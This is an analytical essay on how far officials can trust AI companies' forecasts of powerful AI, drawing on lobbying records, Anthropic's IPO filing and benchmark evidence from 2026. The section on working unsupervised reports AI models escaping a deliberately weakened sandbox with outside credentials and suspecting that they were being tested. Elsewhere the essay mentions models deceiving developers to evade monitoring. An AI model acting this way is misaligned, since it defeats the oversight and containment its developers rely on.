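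The latest filings mostly list specific topics. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

The filings leave out election spending, which is larger. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is almost ten times what it spent on lobbying in its record quarter. An opposing political fund, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* predicted that the fund would back friendlier AI rules, but described the evidence that such money swings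 elections as weak.

### How much a cheap forecast should count

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) sets out the standard model, in which the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the two want similar but not identical things.

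Suppose the right level of urgency for AI policy is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows where. The official wants to match that level, but the company wants the official to go 10 points higher. If the official believed any number the company named, the company would add 10. The official would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and eventually the official could learn nothing from an exact number.

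Cruder messages can still be credible. In this example the company can send at most two such messages, "urgent" when the true level is above 30 and "not urgent" when it is below. The official responds to "urgent" with 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100, and to "not urgent" with 15. When the true level is exactly 30, the company would like the official to choose 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so either message would serve it equally well. If the company wanted the official to go 25 or more points too far, the official could learn nothing from what it said.

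On this model, an official should take "late 2026 or early 2027" to mean little more than "soon". But a biased source still has some value if its interests overlap enough with the listener's.

Some more invented numbers illustrate the effect on belief. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive by a certain date. The company would say "soon" 95% of the time if powerful AI will arrive by then, and 60% of the time if it won't, because saying so is profitable. Out of 100 such cases, the official would hear a true "soon" in 19 and a false one in 48, so hearing "soon" should raise the official's estimate from 20% to 19/67, or about 28%.

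Now suppose the company gives a demonstration that officials would see 80% of the time if the forecast is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Out of 100 such forecasts, they would see it for 16 true ones and 8 false ones, so the same 20% probability should rise to about 67%. Few demonstrations separate true forecasts from false ones this well. An official watching OpenAI's Deep Research write a report on Einstein would probably have seen the same thing even if AGI were 15 years away. The company also chooses what to show and can leave out the failures.

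A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. In the first example, the company would say "not soon" only 5% of the time if powerful AI was close, and 40% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing "not soon" should therefore cut the official's estimate of the chance that powerful AI is close from 20% to about 3%. This is a reason to give some weight to Hassabis's range of five to ten years, though Google has advertising income and so has less need than the other two companies for people to expect AGI soon.

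### The case that the forecasts are a sales pitch

Sceptics can point out that companies have made contradictory requests alongside their forecasts. OpenAI, for example, publicly called for licensing in 2023 and asked for relief from state rules in 2025. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, and had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. If a company calls AI momentous in public but tells regulators that its own product is not high-risk, it is natural to suspect that the public claim is for publicity.

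Anthropic's timing has also invited suspicion. On 1 June 2026 it confidentially submitted draft papers for its share sale. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much its models could already speed up the building of new ones. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, and urged an industry-wide pause in AI development. Investors could take this both as a warning that the product might be dangerous and as evidence that it worked extremely well.

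Gary Marcus, the professor who testified beside Altman in 2023, called Anthropic's post to some degree a "bait and switch". In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he argued that the results showed AI to be a useful coding tool that people could use to build better AI, but that Anthropic then warned about AI that improves itself without people. He thought that kind of AI was much further off and would need new ideas. He still found the coding results interesting and thought the argument for slowing down deserved consideration. His complaint is fair because writing code is only part of AI research, but it doesn't show that automating the rest is many years away.

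The most serious accusation is regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he thought was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, who had compared AI to a mysterious creature and argued that some fear of it was appropriate.

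The mechanism Sacks had in mind is real. A large company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. If complying with a law costs every AI company $10 million, a company with revenue of $30 billion spends about 0.03% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 10%. Frightening forecasts would help to get such a rule passed.

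Clark replied that working with startups had led Anthropic to update its views on regulation and to see the importance of a federal standard, and he offered to work with Sacks on one. His reply was conciliatory but didn't address the accusation about fear. A week later, Amodei gave a better answer. He said that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The law would have required very little of the $100 million company in the example, so it is a poor example of capture through compliance costs.

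Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The form of capture that most worried the experts was roughly the opposite of the one Sacks described. They thought companies would use their influence to get weak rules, no rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen interviewees brought up direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

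A forecast of powerful AI can set the agenda, because an official worrying about its arrival in 2027 has less time for copyright or privacy. The forecast also depends on information that only the company has. But Wei and colleagues collected experts' impressions of how companies influence policy, and didn't measure whether that influence had changed any law. In *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh later gave a broader explanation, arguing that the largest technology companies can simultaneously influence how officials define a problem, which solutions they consider and the politics of choosing one.

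Amba Kak advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI under Biden and now helps run the AI Now Institute. She told the Financial Times that the lobbying in 2026 was "as much about deterring regulation as making the case for" government support, PYMNTS reported. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can serve both purposes when the forecaster adds that China is close behind.

### The case that the companies mean it

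Some of the forecasts are older than the commercial interest. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was already predicting human-level AI on his personal blog in 2009. In December 2011 he left his estimate unchanged, with a mean of 2028. He had a few investors to satisfy by then, but there was no market for general-purpose AI that his forecast could promote, and Google didn't buy DeepMind until 2014.

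OpenAI's founders also talked this way among themselves. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published during its dispute with Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open "as we get closer to building AI". OpenAI was then a month old and had no product. Sutskever didn't say when he expected AI to be built, but he was evidently planning for success in an email that outsiders weren't meant to read.

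Anthropic told private investors much the same as it later told officials. Central Point News' *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, describes the slides Anthropic used to raise money in 2023. The company predicted that its models could begin automating large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. This consistency is only somewhat reassuring, since a company has as much reason to impress investors as officials. Internal plans are better evidence. Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's research institute was asking how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Axios observed that laboratories don't do this for problems they think are decades away.

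The spending is so large that it would be hard to fake. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is almost seven times the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September 2026, and it must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled and that it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion "regardless of actual usage". If AI stopped improving and customers lost interest, these commitments could bankrupt the company.

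But the spending supports a weaker belief than the one Anthropic stated in its forecast. The cloud contracts run for seven to ten years, so they would make sense for a company that expected AI to become steadily more useful, even without a "country of geniuses" in 2027. Signing them also gave Anthropic more reason to persuade others that demand will keep growing.

The companies also have reason to play down the danger. Manufacturers of dangerous products have usually denied the danger, and Amodei thinks AI companies will be tempted to do the same. Axios reported in January 2026 that he had written that there was so much money in AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year", that people would find it very hard to restrain. In *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Big Technology asked him why he talked so much about rapid progress, and he said he wanted to make the point "more forcefully, more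 publicly" as powerful systems got closer. The same profile mentions critics who think he wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition.

Officials who believe AI is dangerous may act against the company that warned them. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reported. If Anthropic had wanted only subsidies and contracts, it would have been safer predicting wonderful products and saying less about weapons.

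### Acts that cost something

A costly act is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be unlikely to do it. Three of Anthropic's are worth testing.

Anthropic has asked for laws that would bind it. Its website proposes a legal framework with duties for "Covered Developers" that focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these risks worse. A government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The framework also addresses models that deceive their own developer to evade its monitoring, which Anthropic has seen its models do in experiments.

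An insincere company might well support rules like these. OpenAI and Google would have the same duties, and Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so it might have to change less than they would. The request would be more convincing if it included something that hurt Anthropic in particular. It still shows some willingness to accept legal risk, which OpenAI's request for protection from state rules does not.

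The Pentagon dispute was more expensive. In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. When Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatens a company's business with military contractors as well as with the military (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Anthropic said the designation could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2026).

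An insincere company would probably have given in, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic cared about those limits. In the end, refusing cost Anthropic less than it had feared. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was about 13 times what it had been in the same period of 2025, and the publicity helped the Claude app reach the top of Apple's download chart.

The refusal is almost no evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. If anything, it is slight evidence against powerful AI arriving soon, since one of Amodei's reasons for ruling out fully autonomous weapons was that current AI was too unreliable for them.

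On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This was odd to publish two months before a record share sale, and a real slowdown would leave Anthropic still paying for computers it had planned to use for training.

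Anthropic gave up much less by writing the essay than it would have by slowing down. Ten days after the essay, it released what it called its most powerful model, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought it had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI. If so, an industry-wide pause would have stopped it from falling further behind.

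The essay made one promise that didn't depend on rivals, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This could be awkward for a company with something to hide. It would also let outsiders see unreleased models and research, which Buchanan, Sullivan and Ball largely couldn't do in government.

On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in the safety of its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. He gave up nothing by making this promise. The founders do have the power to keep it, because their single special share carries 50.1% of the vote and ordinary shareholders can't overrule them. But in a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to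 safety, according to a company figure reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Buyers of the shares can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. US law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not in a first public share sale. Anthropic therefore had much more to lose from a careless sentence in the prospectus than from one in its filing to OSTP.

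| Subject | Officials, 2025 | Investors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What powerful AI can do | Match or exceed Nobel laureates in most fields | "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" |
| When it arrives | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" | Press accounts of the prospectus mention no date |
| Danger | Test results on biological weapons; a risk to national security | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no assurance that safeguards will work |
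| Economic effects | Visible, large-scale effects probably beginning in 2025 | An outside estimate of $22.5 trillion by 2031, described as probably too low |

Anthropic's definition for investors is, if anything, more demanding than its definition for officials. According to The Straits Times, which saw a draft of the prospectus, it includes the ability to control laboratory equipment and to run for weeks with little human help. The article gives no date for when such AI will arrive. If Anthropic had told investors to expect it in early 2027, a few months after they bought their shares, reporters would almost certainly have noticed.

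Anthropic may still have believed its forecast when it left out the date, since any lawyer would want to remove a date that could lead to a lawsuit. But the omission shows that Anthropic was willing to give officials a firm date when being wrong carried no legal penalty. Even its June post, which was not a legal document, put "20XX?" beside the stage at which AI agents could build and train models themselves.

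thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, the core of the company's business plan, and as saying it would lose to rivals without it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that AI-assisted research could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Investors therefore heard roughly the same account of where AI was going as officials had. Amodei had been much more specific in public in September, when he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

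Warning of catastrophe takes less courage than it seems to, because the law that discourages hopeful dates also encourages companies to list every danger. Investors can't easily complain about a risk they were told of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's was still unusually long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38. But thezvi, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Anthropic had played that risk down by mentioning it only briefly.

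Anthropic warned prospective investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa problems for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays Politico. Sacks thought fear-mongering was a strategy for getting favourable treatment, but Anthropic was telling investors that its warnings might bring the opposite. After the Pentagon dispute, that risk was no longer just hypothetical.

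International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported that Anthropic also told investors it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Growth was almost certain to slow, because revenue that rose 13-fold every year would exceed the output of the whole world economy within four years. The statement is therefore little evidence that Anthropic doubted powerful AI was coming.

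### Sincere forecasters can be wrong

The evidence that the companies are sincere is fairly good, especially for Anthropic, but sincerity adds only a little to their credibility. People who think AI will soon change everything are more likely than others to found AI companies and to work at them, and once there they mostly talk to each other. Such a company might sincerely believe that powerful AI is coming soon 95% of the time if that is true and 50% of the time if it is false. If the official who started at 20% is certain that the company says only what it believes, its forecast should raise the official's estimate to about 32%, compared with 28% for a company that might be exaggerating.

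The history of AI contains plenty of sincere mistakes, some by people who knew as much about the field as anyone at the time. Herbert Simon, one of its founders and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was a university professor with no AI company to finance. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists ten years later.

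The companies do have information that Simon lacked, including unreleased models and a decade of data on how performance improves with computing power. Amodei relied on this record when he wrote, in an essay on AI policy, that powerful AI was likely if the trend continued "for only a year or two longer". That forecast is conditional, and neither his honesty nor his company's spending can show that the trend will continue. An official could learn more by comparing what the same people predicted a few years earlier with what their models can do now.

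## How the forecasts compare with what had happened by late 2026

By early December 2026, no company claimed to have built powerful AI. Anthropic had forecast it for late 2026 or early 2027, which left until about the end of March. The forecast looked more likely to be wrong than right, but AI had improved so quickly that the date was much less far-fetched than many people had thought in 2025.

| Forecast | Deadline | Score | Reason |
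|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023: "significant economic impacts" | "Near-term" | Too vague | No size or date |
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023: a "substantial risk" that AI without safeguards could fill the gaps in making biological weapons | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly met | Anthropic judged that its models could help make known weapons; a laboratory trial found no clear effect |
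| Altman to Trump, January 2025, as reported: AGI during the term | January 2029 | Not yet due | Two years left, and AGI undefined |
| Anthropic to OSTP and Clark to the House, 2025: powerful AI "could" be possible by late 2026 or 2027 | None | Too vague | "Could" allows any later date |
| Anthropic to OSTP and Chhabra to the Senate, 2025: powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | Not yet due | Two years left |
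| Anthropic to OSTP: "dramatic" advances, particularly in biology and cybersecurity | March 2027 to March 2029 | Partly met, early | Clear in cybersecurity, less so in biology |
| Anthropic to OSTP: training one model will require five gigawatts | "By 2027" | Not yet due, probably a miss | The largest operating AI data centre drew under one gigawatt |
| Anthropic to OSTP: visible, large-scale economic effects probably begin in 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague | No threshold for "visible" or "large-scale" |
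| OpenAI to OSTP: no reason for AI's gains on benchmarks to stop soon | "Near future" | Met | Models kept mastering hard new tests within a year or two |
| Google to OSTP: computing for running models to grow "by orders of magnitude" | "Coming years" | Too vague | No number or date |
| Clark to the House, June 2025: extremely powerful systems in "18 months or so" | About the end of 2026 | Not yet due | Arguably met if "extremely powerful" is read loosely; probably a miss if it means powerful AI |
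| Clark to the House: powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 | Not yet due, probably a miss | Existing models lacked parts of the definition |
| Clark's written answer, September 2025: very powerful systems in 2026–2027 | December 2027 | Not yet due | A year left |
| OpenAI to OSTP, October 2025: $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add over 5% to GDP growth in three years | Late 2028 at the earliest | Not yet due | The three years were not over |
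| Anthropic to officials, by March 2026: large cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026" | End of 2026 | Too vague | No probability before or after |

None of the fifteen forecasts had clearly failed. The companies deserve only a little credit for this, because five forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong and seven still had time to come true.

Powerful AI by early 2027 is the forecast most worth examining, since Anthropic gave OSTP four properties that such a system must have.

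### Matching a Nobel laureate

Anthropic's filing forecast AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The evidence is strongest in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the Tier 4 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between the two tests, Epoch corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

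Models are mastering other tests just as quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now do so for only months. This fits OpenAI's 2025 statement to OSTP that AI beats people at new benchmarks within a year or two. But once several models get nearly everything right, a test can't show how much better than a person they are.

Unsolved problems avoid that difficulty, and models have started to solve some. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the others could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Anthropic claimed that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One concerned how black holes form as certain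 imaginary universes heat up. A 1983 result showed that they form abruptly in large universes, but the calculation for very small ones, which dates from 2003, had been too laborious to finish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable finished it largely on its own and found that black holes form abruptly there too.

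Finishing a calculation that professional physicists had failed to complete is impressive, but other people had chosen the problem and worked out what would count as an answer. Nobel laureates usually win for finding something nobody knew to look for, or for years of experiments. AI is much weaker at this kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and Anthropic has since released better models.

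Anthropic found a similar weakness in biology when it tested Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Teams of experts used the model for 16 hours on difficult research tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, the test report it publishes with each model.

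A tool that saves an expert nearly three weeks is extremely useful, but an expert still has to judge which of its ideas are good. Models therefore met the Nobel standard on many well-defined mathematics problems, but not across most disciplines.

### Using a computer

Under Anthropic's definition, powerful AI also had to be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld tests this by giving a model ordinary tasks in real software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People tested by its creators completed about 72% of the tasks.

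By spring 2026 the best models were scoring higher than that. R&D World lists Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6% on the original test, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on a corrected version. In September, Anthropic reported further gains in computer use with Opus 5.5.

This property is mostly met. The word "all" remains in doubt because OSWorld's tasks are fairly short and provide little evidence about audio and video, which Anthropic also listed. The human score is also a low bar, since it comes from people who didn't necessarily know the software well. Failing one task in six would be poor performance for an office worker in a program they used every day.

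### Working alone for days or weeks

The filing described an AI that could work through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks", asking for clarification when needed "much like a highly capable employee would". The usual evidence on how long a task AI models can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

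In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, then the longest METR had recorded. But the horizon was only 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By June 2026, Anthropic could cite a METR result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

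METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set doesn't contain enough tasks that long. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. The figure of 16 hours, or two working days, is therefore a minimum.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to two working weeks, or 80 hours, takes 2.3 doublings. Counting from Mythos Preview's evaluation in March 2026, a model would therefore reach a two-week horizon between about December 2026 and February 2027. This would be just in time for Anthropic's forecast, if an AI that fails half its two-week assignments counts as working "much like a highly capable employee". Requiring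 80% success instead of 50% made Opus 4.5's horizon more than ten times shorter.

Anthropic has also given examples from its own tests, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. In one, more than 1,000 agents helped to build a working operating system in eight days. In another, 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, with very little human help. Mathematicians had started the same project in 2024 and expected it to take years. Both jobs suit AI unusually well because an agent can test the code or the proof at every step, which it can't do with a company's strategy for the next year.

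An employee also has to stay within the rules when nobody is watching. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a big improvement in under six months. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

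By late 2026, AI could therefore work unsupervised for days on tasks with clear goals. There is much less evidence that it could be left alone for weeks on the messier work that makes up most people's jobs.

### Controlling equipment

The requirement for physical work is the easiest to meet, because any model that can write code can send commands to a machine built to receive them. Anthropic required only that AI be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools "through digital connections", and didn't say how well.

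In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed rounds of experiments, the robots carried them out, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%. People had built the laboratory and kept it running. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark. A robot that fails a third of its tasks would be useless in most factories, but factory-level reliability was not a condition in the filing.

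Taken literally, the definition was met on equipment, nearly met on computer use, and partly met on intellect and unsupervised work. But Anthropic forecast a single system with all four properties, and nothing released by early December amounts to a "country of geniuses".

### What Anthropic itself claimed

Anthropic's statements in the second half of 2026 support the same conclusion. In August, its *Policy* page said the company expected powerful AI "in the next few years", without naming a year. The page described systems smarter than Nobel laureates in "many" fields, whereas the 2025 filing had specified "most". The new wording is vaguer about the date and sets a slightly lower standard, and it appeared only months before the period in which Anthropic had publicly forecast powerful AI. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the models'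 research abilities as "an early glimpse" of what AI would contribute to science.

Its system cards were blunter. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models put them "well below" its human researchers and engineers at AI research. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

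In the same month, Anthropic published a figure that seems to suggest the opposite. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that none was at AL5.

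To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Having Claude grade Claude's contribution is a weakness, and experienced staff would need to rate a sample of the same tasks to show how much it matters.

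The index and the system cards are compatible, because a research group could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and still depend on people for the most important decisions, such as which experiments are worth running. But a rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months is very fast, and if it continues, "far from substituting" may soon stop being true.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

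The best outside evidence on this came in November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

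The main evidence METR could publish was a set of test scores, including scores for three models Anthropic had not yet released. Since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

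Employees made far larger claims. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

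There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main estimate, because the scores come from tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, though that is still better than relying on Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

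METR's finding is relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under that policy, AI counts as having "dramatically accelerated" progress once overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time this happens, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

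Anthropic's statements on the threshold changed quickly:

- In its August risk report, it did not believe that its models had reached the threshold.
- In September, it saw no sustained doubling of speed due to AI.
- In its October prospectus, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. METR also thought the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

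Four days after METR's findings came out, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not triggered the threshold. thezvi objected that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this after METR's report. METR's estimate relied on a newer internal model, but thezvi considered the two models reasonably close in ability. Anthropic had also deliberately held back some of Mythos 5.2's AI research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models, so the public model is an imperfect guide to what Anthropic could build.

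Anthropic's published account was more cautious than METR's when a higher estimate would have brought new obligations. This counts against the view that Anthropic always exaggerates.

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, the kind of acceleration that an early date depended on, but it still ended the year without a system that it would call powerful AI. That progress is therefore not enough to support the 2027 date. METR was told that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

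### The months left in the window

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay on slowing AI development. He wrote that AI systems still couldn't develop their own successors but might soon be able to. He said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that nobody outside the company could verify the original date or the new one.

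If the dates are right, a model that starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be finished by the end of March. Anthropic's forecast would then come true only if further training made its existing models powerful enough, or if OpenAI or Google built such a model first. The delay would be a weak excuse for missing the forecast, because a run that began in November might not have finished by March either.

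It could also be hard to tell at the time whether the forecast had come true. Clark's forecast to the House committee was only that powerful AI could be "buildable". Anthropic was holding back general release of some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse, so a company might have such a system for months before outsiders could test it. But Anthropic has let METR examine unreleased models once, and it would have little reason to hide a success it had predicted to Congress.

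### Five gigawatts

Anthropic told OSTP that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, less than a fifth of the five gigawatts forecast.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic forecast "networked computing clusters" and a company can link several sites for one training run. Five or six data centres of that size would be enough, if one company owned them and could use them all for the same model. There is no sign that anyone had done this.

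"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year or at any time in it. If it means any time in the year, the deadline is the end of December 2027, 15 months after Epoch's estimate was current. A single site would have to grow 5.3-fold in that time, doubling about every six months. Some companies plan to build on this scale. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana would be able to grow to five gigawatts, but over several years. Anthropic's forecast will probably prove too early, perhaps by a year or two.

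If Anthropic's forecast of electricity demand proved wrong, that would be little evidence about its forecast of powerful AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without any acceleration in training compute, so better methods seem to have produced some of the progress that Anthropic had expected to come from using more electricity. The power forecast still mattered to officials in its own right. A government that had planned around Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target might have approved more power plants than training needed, although running the models also takes a great deal of power.

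### Biological weapons

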